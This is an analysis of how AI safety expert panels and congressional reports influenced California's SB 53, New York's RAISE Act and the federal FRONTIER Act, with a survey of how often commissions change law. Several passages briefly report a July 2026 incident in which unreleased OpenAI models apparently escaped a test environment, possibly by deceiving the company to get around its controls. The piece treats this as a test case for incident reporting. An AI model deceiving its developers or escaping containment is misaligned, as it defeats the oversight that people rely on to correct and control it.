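SB 53 protects employees slightly more than the Public Press reported. It said that they receive no protection until harm has occurred, except when they predict a catastrophe. But an employee who qualifies can also report that the company has broken SB 53, for example by ignoring its own safety framework, and needs only reasonable cause to believe it. Other employees can still report violations under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 does not protect an engineer outside the safety team who reports a dangerous practice that breaks no law.

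The September text protects reports of a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety". This is close to the federal standard that Bullock and Arnold had urged the panel to adopt in April, but the panel declined. Their comments may have reached the legislature by another route, or the drafters may have copied federal law. The phrase did not broaden the protection as Bullock and Arnold had hoped, because legislators added that the danger must result from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

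Incident reporting became narrower as well. The July version of the bill required developers to report any theft of a model's weights. The signed law requires them to report a theft, or a loss of control of a model, only if someone is injured or killed. The Assembly also removed a duty to tell the state when a model first crossed one of the developer's own danger thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended starting with a narrow definition of an incident, so legislators could fairly claim some support for these changes. But the report also praised systems in other industries that collect near misses, and SB 53 doesn't require developers to report most of those.

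The remaining cuts affected enforcement and scope:

- The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million per violation.
- The state's attorney general lost the power to update the definition of a large developer. The Department of Technology can now only recommend changes, and a model trained with less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations falls outside the law, however capable it is, until the legislature acts.
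- Developers no longer have to publish their assessments of risks from models they use internally. They send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, which must keep them confidential.

Some changes strengthened the bill. In July, legislators lowered the number of casualties in the definition of a catastrophic risk from 100 to 50. By September, the bill required large developers to comply with their safety frameworks as well as publish them, with fines for failing to do so. The last amendments also extended the requirements for incident reporting and basic reports on new models to frontier developers with revenue below $500 million.

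The legislature's staff scaled back their claims about how much of the report the bill incorporated. In July, the Assembly committee wrote that the bill incorporated "major provisions and recommendations" from the report. In September, the committee wrote that the bill incorporated "some" of them, and the Senate's analysts wrote that it attempted to implement some.

### Did the report produce the law?

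This question is easier to answer in three parts: what the bill contained, whether the legislature passed it, and whether Newsom signed it.

The report probably affected the contents of SB 53. Both Assembly analyses state that the bill "seeks to implement" the recommendations, and the law's opening findings mention both the group and its report. The dates and the three criteria for thresholds are also consistent with the report's influence. The change from SB 1047's binding safety duties to disclosure matches the report's emphasis on transparency, but Wiener could have made that change without the report, because a milder bill is the obvious next step after a veto.

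There is little evidence that the legislature needed the report. It had passed SB 1047, a much tougher bill, before the panel existed.

Newsom's signature is harder to explain. He rejected one bill, received the report and then signed another bill by the same senator. The report may have influenced him, but the second bill also required much less of companies. It didn't create a state board, require a shutdown capability or audits, or ban the release of dangerous models. Anthropic supported the bill, and in its letter to the legislature praised its use of disclosure instead of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates".

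Newsom's stated objections to SB 1047 don't settle the matter either. He had complained that the bill covered only the largest models, but SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and reserves its main duties for companies with high revenue, which is even further from what he had asked for. Either he had changed his mind, or the objection had mattered less to him than the burden on companies.

Newsom signed SB 53 after the September cuts had removed audits and contractors from it. If he had signed mainly because the bill followed his experts' advice, those cuts should have made him less willing to sign, so they also count against the simplest version of the claim. The companies' objections explain the cuts better than the report does.

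Still, lobbying and the report could have worked together. Newsom had promised to act on evidence, and the report let him sign a bill without appearing to reverse himself. Anthropic cited the panel's principle of "trust but verify" in support of SB 53, while the bill's critics used other passages to ask for amendments. Both sides accepted the report as an authority, which may have narrowed the argument to how the state should require disclosure. The report probably supplied some of the details and made signing easier to defend, while the bill's light demands probably did more to make it acceptable, though private documents could show otherwise.

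Three kinds of documents would help most in judging whether the report influenced the law. The first is Wiener's unpublished drafts. If he had written the July clauses before March, the report only gave him a justification for them. The second is the governor's correspondence about the bill. Requests from his staff to follow the report more closely would suggest that the report had influence, while requests to reduce the burden on companies would support the rival explanation. The third is a record of who proposed each September amendment.

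The Public Press tried to obtain the third. Wiener told its reporter that he could not recall the details of the late changes, and his spokesperson declined to name the people involved. His staff confirmed that he had talked to TechNet, a trade group that represents AI companies, and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance". The Senate Rules Committee released letters that companies and campaigners had sent to committees, but withheld direct communications with Wiener's office. The exemption it used is optional, so both he and the committee could still publish them.

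### New York's law without a panel

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 without commissioning a panel like California's. Like SB 53, the act required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It gave them 72 hours to report an incident, while SB 53 gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Its fines were also much larger than California's, at up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

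The comparison is less reliable on audits and whistleblower protections. The California Assembly committee said the RAISE Act included both, but its footnote links to an earlier version of the bill. The San Francisco Public Press reported that New York would instead rely on an existing state law to protect employees who report dangers.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a transparency law for frontier AI, without a panel. California might not have done the same without its panel, because New York's legislators could read SB 1047 and California's draft report, and they were not trying to win over a governor who had just vetoed a similar bill.

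Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before she signed the act in December 2025. OpenAI and Leading the Future, a political group funded partly by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had lobbied her to align it with California's law. The Public Press, citing City & State New York, reports that Hochul sent legislators a draft that replaced their whole text with language taken almost word for word from SB 53. It adds that the sponsors resisted and kept stronger rules on accountability and liability.

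In both states, the legislature was willing to go further than the governor, and companies concentrated on weakening the text before the governor signed it. The California panel may also have influenced the law in New York, which had not asked for its advice, if Hochul's draft kept clauses that the panel's report had shaped.

### The first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and official evidence on how it works is not yet available. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries of incidents, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. The Department of Technology's first advice on the thresholds is due by 1 January 2027, as is a plan for CalCompute if the state has funded it. The Government Operations Agency estimated that the plan would cost $2.5 million.

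The published safety frameworks are the easiest part to judge so far, and they vary widely. Bullock noted that xAI's framework was cursory and its competitors' were fuller, a contrast that fits the law's design. SB 53 lists the topics a framework must cover but sets no standard for how safe a model has to be. It also fines a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a company that makes specific promises takes on more legal risk than one that makes vague ones. Bullock and Arnold had warned the panel about a similar incentive in their comments on whistleblowers.

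The detailed frameworks from other companies are limited evidence of the law's effect, since Anthropic told the legislature that SB 53 would formalise practices that it and many competitors already followed. For those companies, the law matters mainly if it stops them from weakening those practices later, and one year is too short to tell whether it will.

The July 2026 breakout of OpenAI's unreleased models shows how much the September amendments could matter. If nobody was hurt and the damage stayed below $1 billion, OpenAI would have had to report the incident to California only if the models had deceived the company to get around its controls, the deception had happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and it had shown a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute nearly every part of these conditions. OpenAI might also have had to mention the danger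 in its regular summary of risks from internal use, but the public would not have seen that summary.

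## From bipartisan reports to bills in Congress

California enacted its law fifteen weeks after Newsom's experts finished their report. The Senate roadmap came out in May 2024 and the House task force's report that December, but by December 2026 Congress still hadn't passed a law on frontier model safety. It did act on one narrower recommendation, and Representative Jay Obernolte, who chaired the task force, now has a bill with sponsors from both parties.

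### What became of the 2024 recommendations

The clearest success concerned deepfakes. The senators had supported considering a law against sharing intimate images without consent. In May 2025 President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish such images, including AI-generated ones, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. Only two House members voted against it. Victims and their families had campaigned for the law, so the roadmap was probably a small part of the reason it passed.

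The recommendations on research and frontier models did much worse.

| Recommendation | Position in 2026 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| $32 billion a year for research | About $3.3 billion a year | No tax or cut to pay for it |
| National AI Research Resource | About $30 million a year | Money, and no law to make it permanent |
| Government testing of models | CAISI runs tests, but no law establishes it | Change of administration |
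| Possible transparency rules for developers | A House bill in committee | Pre-emption and the calendar |

The House task force delivered its report 17 days before that Congress ended, which left little time to act on it. Bills that haven't passed by the end of a Congress expire. Some members of the task force, including Anna Eshoo and Michelle Steel, were also leaving Congress. House leaders had set up the task force to develop proposals for legislation, according to NOTUS's *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations*, but the remaining members had to pursue their ideas in a new Congress under a new president.

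Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. That June, the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The office kept testing models, so government testing continued under the new president without any action by Congress. But a commerce secretary could also close the office without Congress, unless a law prevented it.

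Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would establish the office in law, in April 2024, a month before Young and three colleagues published the roadmap. Obernolte had co-sponsored a bill for the National AI Research Resource in July 2023. Under the rules of recommendation tracing, neither idea can have come from the 2024 reports, which endorsed bills their own authors were already promoting.

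Pre-emption has been the hardest obstacle to remove. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a larger bill (eWeek, *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*). By November Republicans were promoting similar language again (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Only Congress or a court can override a state law, so anyone who wanted one national standard still needed a bill.

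### From the task force to the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte is the main link between the task force and that bill. He and Trahan released their draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026. On 23 July they introduced a shorter version, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925).

The FRONTIER Act has six sponsors, three from each party. Two of the Republicans, Obernolte and Scott Franklin, had served on the task force, but none of the Democrats had. Ted Lieu, the task force's co-chair, is not a sponsor. In May 2025 he and Obernolte sponsored a bill to protect AI whistleblowers, but by 2026 he was working with another Republican on the "kill switch" bill.

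The sponsors don't claim that their bill carries out the task force's report. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Rep. Obernolte's office traces the bill to the June draft and never mentions the task force. Senator Wiener's office, by contrast, presented SB 53 as the work of California's experts. Politicians usually like to credit their bills to a respected bipartisan source, but perhaps a report from the previous Congress no longer seemed worth citing.

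The task force's interests are easiest to recognise in the parts of the June draft that Obernolte and Trahan later dropped. The draft ran to 269 pages, according to CQ-Roll Call's Allison Mollenkamp. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) covers frontier models only in the first of its four titles. The others include AI lessons in schools, scholarships, labour statistics, cybersecurity, cooling for data centres and the National AI Research Resource. The task force's report had chapters on education and work, research, and energy. Its influence on these parts may have been indirect, because DLA Piper found that the draft took provisions from several existing bipartisan bills, including the latest version of Cantwell and Young's.

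*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger bill. It revises the larger bill's material on frontier models and omits whistleblower protection, education and research funding.

Committee jurisdiction is a plausible reason for the cuts. The House sent H.R. 9925 to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. The June draft also dealt with schools, employment disputes and financial crime, so several other committees could have asked to examine it, and any of them could have held it up.

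### Three provisions compared

The table sets three provisions beside what published summaries report of the task force's text.

| Provision | Task force, December 2024 | Draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-emption | Possible routes, and a study of existing rules | Three-year ban on state laws specifically regulating model development | Ban on new state duties in three subjects, with no end date |
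| Outside checks | Testing methods led by industry | Licensed auditors, twice a year | Yearly audits, plus licensed assessors for the largest developers |
| Incident reporting | None found | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |

According to Lawfare's summary, the task force listed options for Congress on pre-emption, and that list would have supported almost any later bill. Obernolte and Trahan had to choose an option, and they changed their minds within seven weeks.

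The June version was broad but temporary. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is narrower and covers only state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting that concern catastrophic risks. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and set rules for their own purchases. California could probably also keep SB 53's whistleblower protections.

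The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says that the clause is aimed at SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The text is less clear, because it stops states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, and California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not new. Opponents of pre-emption gained a narrower clause but lost the requirement that Congress reconsider it after three years.

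Outside checks changed even more. The task force had wanted industry to lead on testing methods, but the June draft would have made developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue hire auditors licensed by the government. The July bill has two levels:

- A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. It could choose any competent auditor, provided neither had a financial interest in the other.
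- A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period, would also need a licensed assessor to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough.

To get a licence, an assessor would submit its methods to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have to find the assessor independent of the AI industry. The assessor would then judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A dangerous model could pass if the assessor expected it to cure enough diseases, and the bill's definition gives no method for weighing a cure against an attack.

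The bill also changes liability, but only to protect licensed assessors. Nobody could sue one over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious physical injury. This might persuade more firms to do the work, but it would leave the loss of their licence as the main deterrent to carelessness.

The incident-reporting provision has the least connection to the task force. Both versions would cover any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt, whereas SB 53 covers only those that cause injury or death. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the July 2026 breakout under either version. The reports would go to the federal government and to state attorneys general who asked for them, so the public might still learn little.

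### State laws, company proposals and the events of 2026

Much of the text came from California. Both federal versions use SB 53's casualty and damage figures to define a catastrophe. They also list the same crimes as SB 53 that a model might commit without human oversight, ending with "theft by false pretense", a phrase that two groups of drafters are unlikely to have chosen independently. The June draft also has SB 53's deadlines for reporting incidents, but by July the main deadline matched New York's.

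One of the California panel's criteria for thresholds also reached Congress through SB 53. The June draft directed CAISI's director to consider how well an entity "can discern" whether the rules apply to it. So the California panel, which Congress had never consulted through the task force, had a more distinctive influence on the draft's rules for frontier models than the task force did.

That mark disappeared in July. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them. As under SB 53, a dangerous model trained with less computing power than the threshold would not be covered until legislators amended the law.

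Company proposals are harder to trace. The $500 million revenue threshold in the June draft matches the one in SB 53, whose drafters had adopted Anthropic's suggestion of a revenue test. In 2025 Anthropic also suggested a test based on about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending, and the July bill uses $1 billion over three years. Its drafters may have borrowed the figure, but they could also have chosen such a round number independently. OpenAI published its federal blueprint on 2 June, the date printed on the draft, so the blueprint's ideas could have reached the draft only through private discussions.

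The licensed assessors also have a state precedent in SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, which proposed that the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models.

The largest addition probably came from events. The June draft has no section on emergency orders. Eight days after its release, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. The July bill has 17 pages on how the secretary of commerce could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk:

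1. The secretary makes a preliminary decision and issues a provisional order. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first. The order lasts at most 45 days.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
3. The secretary can then issue a final order, with written reasons, for 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding.
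4. The developer can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington.

No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Obernolte and Trahan would give the government a strong power but confine it to one procedure. This fits the Fable 5 dispute well, although the sponsors don't mention the dispute. A president might easily avoid the limit by giving a different main reason for a restriction, such as keeping technology from foreign nationals, and arguing that the procedure did not apply.

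OpenAI's breakout is a less likely source and was more useful as an argument for the bill. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, said on 23 July that a model had escaped its developer's test environment "just this week". The bill's text is dated 22 July, which left little time after the breakout to draft such a detailed section.

Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor, said that researchers, experts and civil society had helped improve the June draft. Publishing a draft and inviting criticism worked much as it had in California, but the pre-emption clause changed far more than most of the California panel's recommendations had.

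### Where the bill stands

On 9 September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed only H.R. 9925's introduction and referral to committee. Congress returned the following week for a brief session before members left to campaign until mid-November (Shutt, *Congress returns before midterms, but no action expected on AI*, 2026). On 16 September, Everett and Gold's *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (2026) described the window before the elections as essentially shut, though a few senators were still trying.

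In December AI bills were still in committee, and members were already discussing what the next Congress would do, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). H.R. 9925 will expire on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it and Trump signs it first, which is very unlikely in four weeks. Suhas Subramanyam, another Democratic sponsor, had called the bill imperfect but said Congress needed one that "can actually pass this Congress".

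The calendar is only part of the reason for the delay. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers broadly more willing to regulate in September but did not expect a quick result. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the delay to a lack of consensus and Trump's continued opposition to regulation. He was not certain to sign even a bill with equal numbers of Republican and Democratic sponsors.

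The sponsors can reintroduce the bill in January, but Democrats won both chambers in November, so Trahan's party will run the House committees and Obernolte will be in the minority. Democrats who disliked the pre-emption clause will have less reason to accept it in exchange for Republican support in the House. To pass a bill, Democrats will still need Republican votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

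### The Atlantic Council's honorary co-chairs

There is no good evidence that the honorary co-chairs of the Atlantic Council's commission carried its recommendations into bills. Obernolte is the most likely to have done so, because his June draft covers several of the same subjects as the commission's report, including incident reporting and the National AI Research Resource. But he had supported the research resource since 2023, and the draft's incident rules closely follow California's. Young's bill on government testing also predates the commission.

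Neither Obernolte's press release nor Trahan's summary mentions the commission. The FRONTIER Act also omits the commission's more distinctive proposals, such as the national scorecard and the $32 billion research target. There is overlap, but these politicians probably brought more ideas to the commission than they took from it.

### Bills that needed no panel

Some members of Congress wrote proposals without a task force or commission. By September 2026 they had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026).

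Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who ran a subcommittee together, published a framework in September 2023 that would require developers of the most sophisticated models to get a licence. They needed only each other's agreement, and their framework came out eight months before the roadmap from the Senate's bipartisan AI working group. In September 2025 they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require the Department of Energy to test advanced AI systems and would bar developers from releasing any that had not gone through the department's programme.

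A Republican and a Democratic senator with similar fears agreed on licensing, which makes it less likely that the panels left it out because no Republican and Democrat could agree on it. But a panel of 24 legislators, chosen to represent both parties, would have included people who thought those fears were exaggerated.

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, took up another subject that the panels had avoided. Her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* describes a duty of care that would require AI developers to prevent and reduce foreseeable harm to users. Like Hawley, she could propose a rule that many in her party dislike, because she didn't need a whole panel's endorsement.

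Cantwell set out her own framework in October 2026. She is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and is in line to chair it in January, which would let her decide which bills get a hearing. The June draft had already drawn on her earlier bill with Young on government testing, so she has influenced federal proposals without sitting on either 2024 panel.

Other Democrats are preparing bills on independent testing, consumer protection and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. The 2024 panels said much less about making companies pay for harm. A party that expects to control both chambers has less need to leave out provisions the other party opposes, unless it needs that party's support to reach 60 votes in the Senate.

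None of these proposals had become law by December 2026. Their authors could be more definite because they worked without a panel, but the proposals still needed enough votes under the Senate's rules and the president's approval.

### Whether the White House accord replaced a law

The administration got companies to act faster than Congress did. On 29 September 2026, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

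On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

The accord's main advantage is speed, since the FRONTIER Act would give developers at least a year after it became law to arrange their first audit. But the act would also cover companies that hadn't signed the accord, require developers to publish a redacted audit report and allow fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. A company that breaks a voluntary commitment may face bad publicity or the president's anger, but these are less predictable than a fine.

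H.R. 9925 had already gone seven weeks without any recorded action by 9 September, so the accord did not cause it to stall. The accord also cannot give companies the national standard many of them want, because a voluntary agreement cannot override state law. Any company that wants relief from the laws in California, New York and Illinois still has a reason to negotiate with Congress.

Voluntary promises can make a law easier to pass. In California, it was hard to argue that SB 53 required something impossible or ruinously expensive, because companies had already published safety frameworks. If six leading companies have auditors in January, they will find it hard to tell Congress that auditing is premature.

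The accord could still take the place of a federal law while Trump is president, because it gives him a reason to veto a stricter bill and wavering Republicans a reason to wait. The standards due on 31 January will be an early indication of whether it does. Congress can copy them into a bill if they specify what an auditor must check and who may see the results. If they leave those choices to each company, legislators will have to settle the questions on which the sponsors' June and July texts differed.

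## How often commissions change the law

The AI reports published since 2024 are too few and too recent to give a success rate. The best figures come from the political scientist Jordan Tama, who has followed up 51 American commissions on national security. Two later commissions on technology seem to have done unusually well, though estimates of their success vary with who did the counting and what they included.

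### Fifty-one commissions on national security

Tama, in *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, defines a commission as a temporary panel that Congress or the executive branch creates, with at least one private citizen among its members. It can only advise, and it must finish within four years. The House AI task force wouldn't qualify, because all its members were legislators. Neither would the Atlantic Council's commission, because no government created it.

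Tama studied every such commission on national security that reported between 1981 and 2006. He measured their influence in two ways, both discussed in *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16*, a review of his book (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012). First, he checked whether the government had adopted a commission's main recommendations, at least in part, within two years. Second, he interviewed 209 commissioners, staff and officials and asked them to rate a commission's effect on policy from 1 (none) to 5 (very large). The median score was 2.95. The 9/11 Commission scored highest, at 4.61, and a 1992 commission on women in the armed forces scored lowest, at 1.33.

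The two measures can give different results. A commission on terrorism led by Paul Bremer scored 3.08, although the government adopted none of its main proposals in the next eighteen months. The Aspin–Brown Commission on the intelligence agencies scored only 2.78. Loch Johnson, a reviewer who had worked for it, thought it deserved a higher score because it had prompted many quiet administrative changes. He also pointed out that some scores came from only two interviews, and that the median was six. Tama replied that officials must have considered quiet changes in their ratings. With so few raters, though, a difference of 0.3 between two ordinary commissions means very little.

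*Recipe for Success* (2025), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, cites Tama's research on how often commissions' recommendations are adopted. When the executive branch created a commission in response to a crisis, about half of its recommendations were implemented, on average. For commissions without a crisis, about 31% were fully adopted.

An older study that Tama cites seems to agree. In 1975 Thomas Wolanin reported that the government had acted on an important recommendation from roughly half of 99 commissions. But he counted commissions, not recommendations, so a panel would be a success even if the government adopted one important proposal and ignored twenty others.

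Amy Zegart was more pessimistic than Tama after studying twelve reviews of intelligence and counterterrorism conducted between 1991 and the attacks of September 2001. Most of them recommended similar reforms, and the government did little. She counted a reform as a success only if the government carried it out, whereas Tama required only that the government adopt it. The panels she studied also worked in a decade when no major crisis was pushing politicians to act.

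### What the influential ones had in common

Tama (2011), in *Implications and the Effort to End the Iraq War*, reports that commissions had more influence if they followed a crisis (a disaster or government scandal), if the executive branch created them, or if they had a fairly narrow mandate. A crisis makes the existing policy unpopular, but politicians may not know what to replace it with. A commission can give them a proposal to unite around. The executive branch can appoint members faster than Congress can, so its panels are more likely to report while people still want change. A narrow mandate makes it easier for members to agree.

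Tama also thinks unanimity is important, because a joint proposal from a prestigious bipartisan panel looks politically safe as well as sound. He thinks this credibility matters more than technical expertise. But unanimity can't be enough, since more than two-thirds of the panels he studied in *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (2011) achieved it.

Appointment rules can make unanimity more or less likely. The 9/11 Commission had five Democrats and five Republicans, none in public office, and all ten signed its report. The parties appointed unequal numbers to the commission on the 2008 financial crisis, and it split along party lines (Wright, in an overview of past congressional commissions). Democrats are about to control both chambers, so the Economy of the Future Commission Act would give them six of the ten votes.

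The 9/11 Commission broke two of Tama's rules, since Congress created it and its mandate was broad. Its members made up for this by campaigning, which they continued with private money after the commission closed. They also published report cards on what the government had done. By contrast, Harold Brown, who led the Aspin–Brown Commission, admitted to Tama, "We didn't make a big push."

Crises can lead to reforms without commissions too, so the statistics alone can't show that the commissions caused the reforms. Tama's interviews are better evidence. In 2004 President George W. Bush appointed a commission to examine why the intelligence agencies had been wrong about Iraq's weapons, mainly to relieve political pressure before an election. It proposed putting the FBI's intelligence and counterterrorism work under a single national security service. The FBI's director objected, but Bush overruled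 him. A senior FBI official later told Tama that Bush did so because of the commission's report. Nobody has published comparable testimony about SB 53.

Sometimes a report has no effect until there is a crisis. In January 2001 the Hart-Rudman Commission warned of a direct attack on American soil and proposed a homeland security agency. The new administration largely ignored the report until the attacks that September, and Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002. That was 22 months after the report, just within Tama's two-year limit. The AI reports that Congress has neglected could likewise lead to legislation after a serious accident.

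The effect of agreement itself is harder to establish, because panels that agree may have had easier subjects, and Tama's comparisons and interviews can't rule this out. An experiment could rule it out by showing legislators the same AI proposal with an endorsement from one party, both or neither, and comparing their support. A second version could tell some voters that nearly all of a panel's experts agreed and tell others nothing. Without such a comparison, a panel can't know how much influence it gains by weakening a recommendation until everyone accepts it.

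### The counts for two technology commissions

The defence act that President Trump signed in August 2018 created the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI), which later proposed the $32 billion research target, and the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which dealt with cyberattacks. The Solarium Commission's records are much better than NSCAI's.

The Solarium commission published 82 recommendations in March 2020. Nine months later, Congress passed the 2021 defence act, which contained 22 of the commission's provisions according to FDD. Tama puts the number at 25 in Good Authority's *Members of Congress want a commission to investigate the Capitol invasion*. The counts may differ because one treats parts of a proposal as separate provisions.

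A successor project called CSC 2.0 has followed the recommendations since then. Ma (2025), in *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*, gives these shares of the original 82:

| Year | Fully implemented | Partly implemented or close to it | On track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 22% | 13% | 44% |
| 2022 | 30% | 28% | 27% |
| 2023 | 40% | 28% | 22% |
| 2024 | 48% | 32% | 12% |
| 2025 | 35% | 34% | 17% |

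"Fully implemented" means the government has passed a law, issued an executive order or taken other definitive action. The 2021 figure corresponds to 18 recommendations. The defence act had more provisions than that, presumably because some covered only part of a recommendation. The middle column can include recommendations in a bill that has "a clear path to approval" but is not yet law.

The fall in 2025, from 39 recommendations to 29, came after the new administration cut staff and closed offices. That August, for example, the director of national intelligence announced the closure of a centre for cyber threat intelligence that the commission had wanted to strengthen. Tama would not have counted such a loss, because he checked only whether the government adopted a proposal within two years. A panel that wants lasting change should prefer Ma's method, even though using it means judging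 the commission by decisions that later governments made.

CSC 2.0 is part of FDD, and its job is to promote the recommendations as well as track them. It deserves credit for publishing a large fall, but its summaries are more optimistic than its data supports. Ma writes that "more than three-quarters" of all 116 recommendations, including those from later papers, are implemented or close to it. Her chart shows 42 implemented and 37 close, which is 68%. FDD's memo, published the same month, says that three-quarters "have been implemented", about double the share that Ma counts as fully implemented.

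The memo also compares the Solarium commission with Tama's average for commissions without a crisis. It says the government fully or partly implemented 58% of the Solarium recommendations within two years, compared with an average of 31%. But it describes the 31% as fully adopted, and the Solarium figure for full implementation in 2022 was 30%, which would make the commission about average. If Tama's figure also includes partial adoption, as the reviewers' description of his method suggests, the commission did nearly twice as well as average. Even that comparison is rough, because Tama looked only at each commission's main recommendations.

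The only figure for the NSCAI is much less reliable. *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear*, a newsletter item from late 2021 that cites Wired, reports that the commission's recommendations were in "over 190 laws this year alone". Congress passed fewer than 100 laws of any kind in 2021, so the figure probably refers to individual provisions, perhaps including some in bills that had not passed. Without a list of what was counted, nobody can turn it into a success rate. A generous count could also mislead by including provisions such as AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022, Section 247*, which only requires reports and briefings on the commission's recommendations for the Defense Department and adopts none of them.

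### How the denominator changes the rate

In a hypothetical example, a panel on AI makes 40 recommendations. Agencies or companies can carry out 16 of them without a new law, and the other 24 need legislation. Ten of those 24 were already in bills when the panel reported. Two years later, a researcher counts what has happened.

| Recommendations counted (invented figures) | Number | Fully adopted | Fully or partly adopted |
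|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40 | 16 (40%) | 24 (60%) |
| Only those that need a law | 24 | 6 (25%) | 11 (46%) |
| Only those that need a law and weren't already in a bill | 14 | 1 (7%) | 4 (29%) |

The panel could truthfully say that the government had acted on 60% of its recommendations, even if only one of its new ideas for legislation had become law.

The bottom row is the best guide to whether the panel gave legislators new ideas, but it can miss a panel's influence on ideas that already existed. Tama found that most commission recommendations were not original. The 9/11 Commission's most famous proposal, a director of national intelligence, goes back at least to 1971 but gained momentum only after the commission endorsed it. A strict count of new ideas would leave out this proposal, one of the clearest successes in his study. Panels that endorse an existing bill, as the 2024 AI reports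 did with the National AI Research Resource, should get credit if there is evidence that they helped it pass.

None of these rates weights recommendations by importance. A new federal department and a yearly briefing each count as one recommendation, so a panel can raise its rate by asking for more briefings. A researcher can avoid this by having someone pick out the main recommendations before anyone knows which succeeded.

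### Why the two commissions did well

FDD's explanation of why the Solarium commission succeeded comes mostly from the commission's own members and staff, who had reason to credit their own decisions. But the explanation is specific, and it can be partly checked against the NSCAI's experience.

Four of the Solarium commission's fourteen members were sitting legislators. Its co-chair Angus King sat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Jim Langevin chaired a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee, so they could press for the commission's proposals when those committees wrote the defence bill. Another four members came from the executive branch, so agencies could object to a proposal before publication instead of spending months reviewing it afterwards.

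Sitting legislators are not essential, though, since the NSCAI had none among its fifteen members. They can also be a liability. Twelve of the eighteen members of President Obama's 2010 commission on the national debt were sitting legislators, and only eleven members backed the final proposals. Tama blames pressure from legislators' own parties and would have preferred respected former legislators. Including legislators doesn't guarantee action in Congress either. The House AI task force consisted entirely of legislators, but Nextgov's *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group's recs* (2025) found that its legislative recommendations had made no progress by June 2025. A few legislators on the relevant committees seem more useful than a majority.

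Both commissions wrote bill text. The Solarium staff turned 54 of their 82 recommendations into more than 250 pages of draft legislation. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) included an appendix of legislative language, a year before the commission's final report. With the text already drafted, a legislator who likes a recommendation can put it into a bill immediately. Drafting also made the recommendations more precise. One Solarium team leader told FDD that the staff were happy to be so specific "that people could disagree with us".

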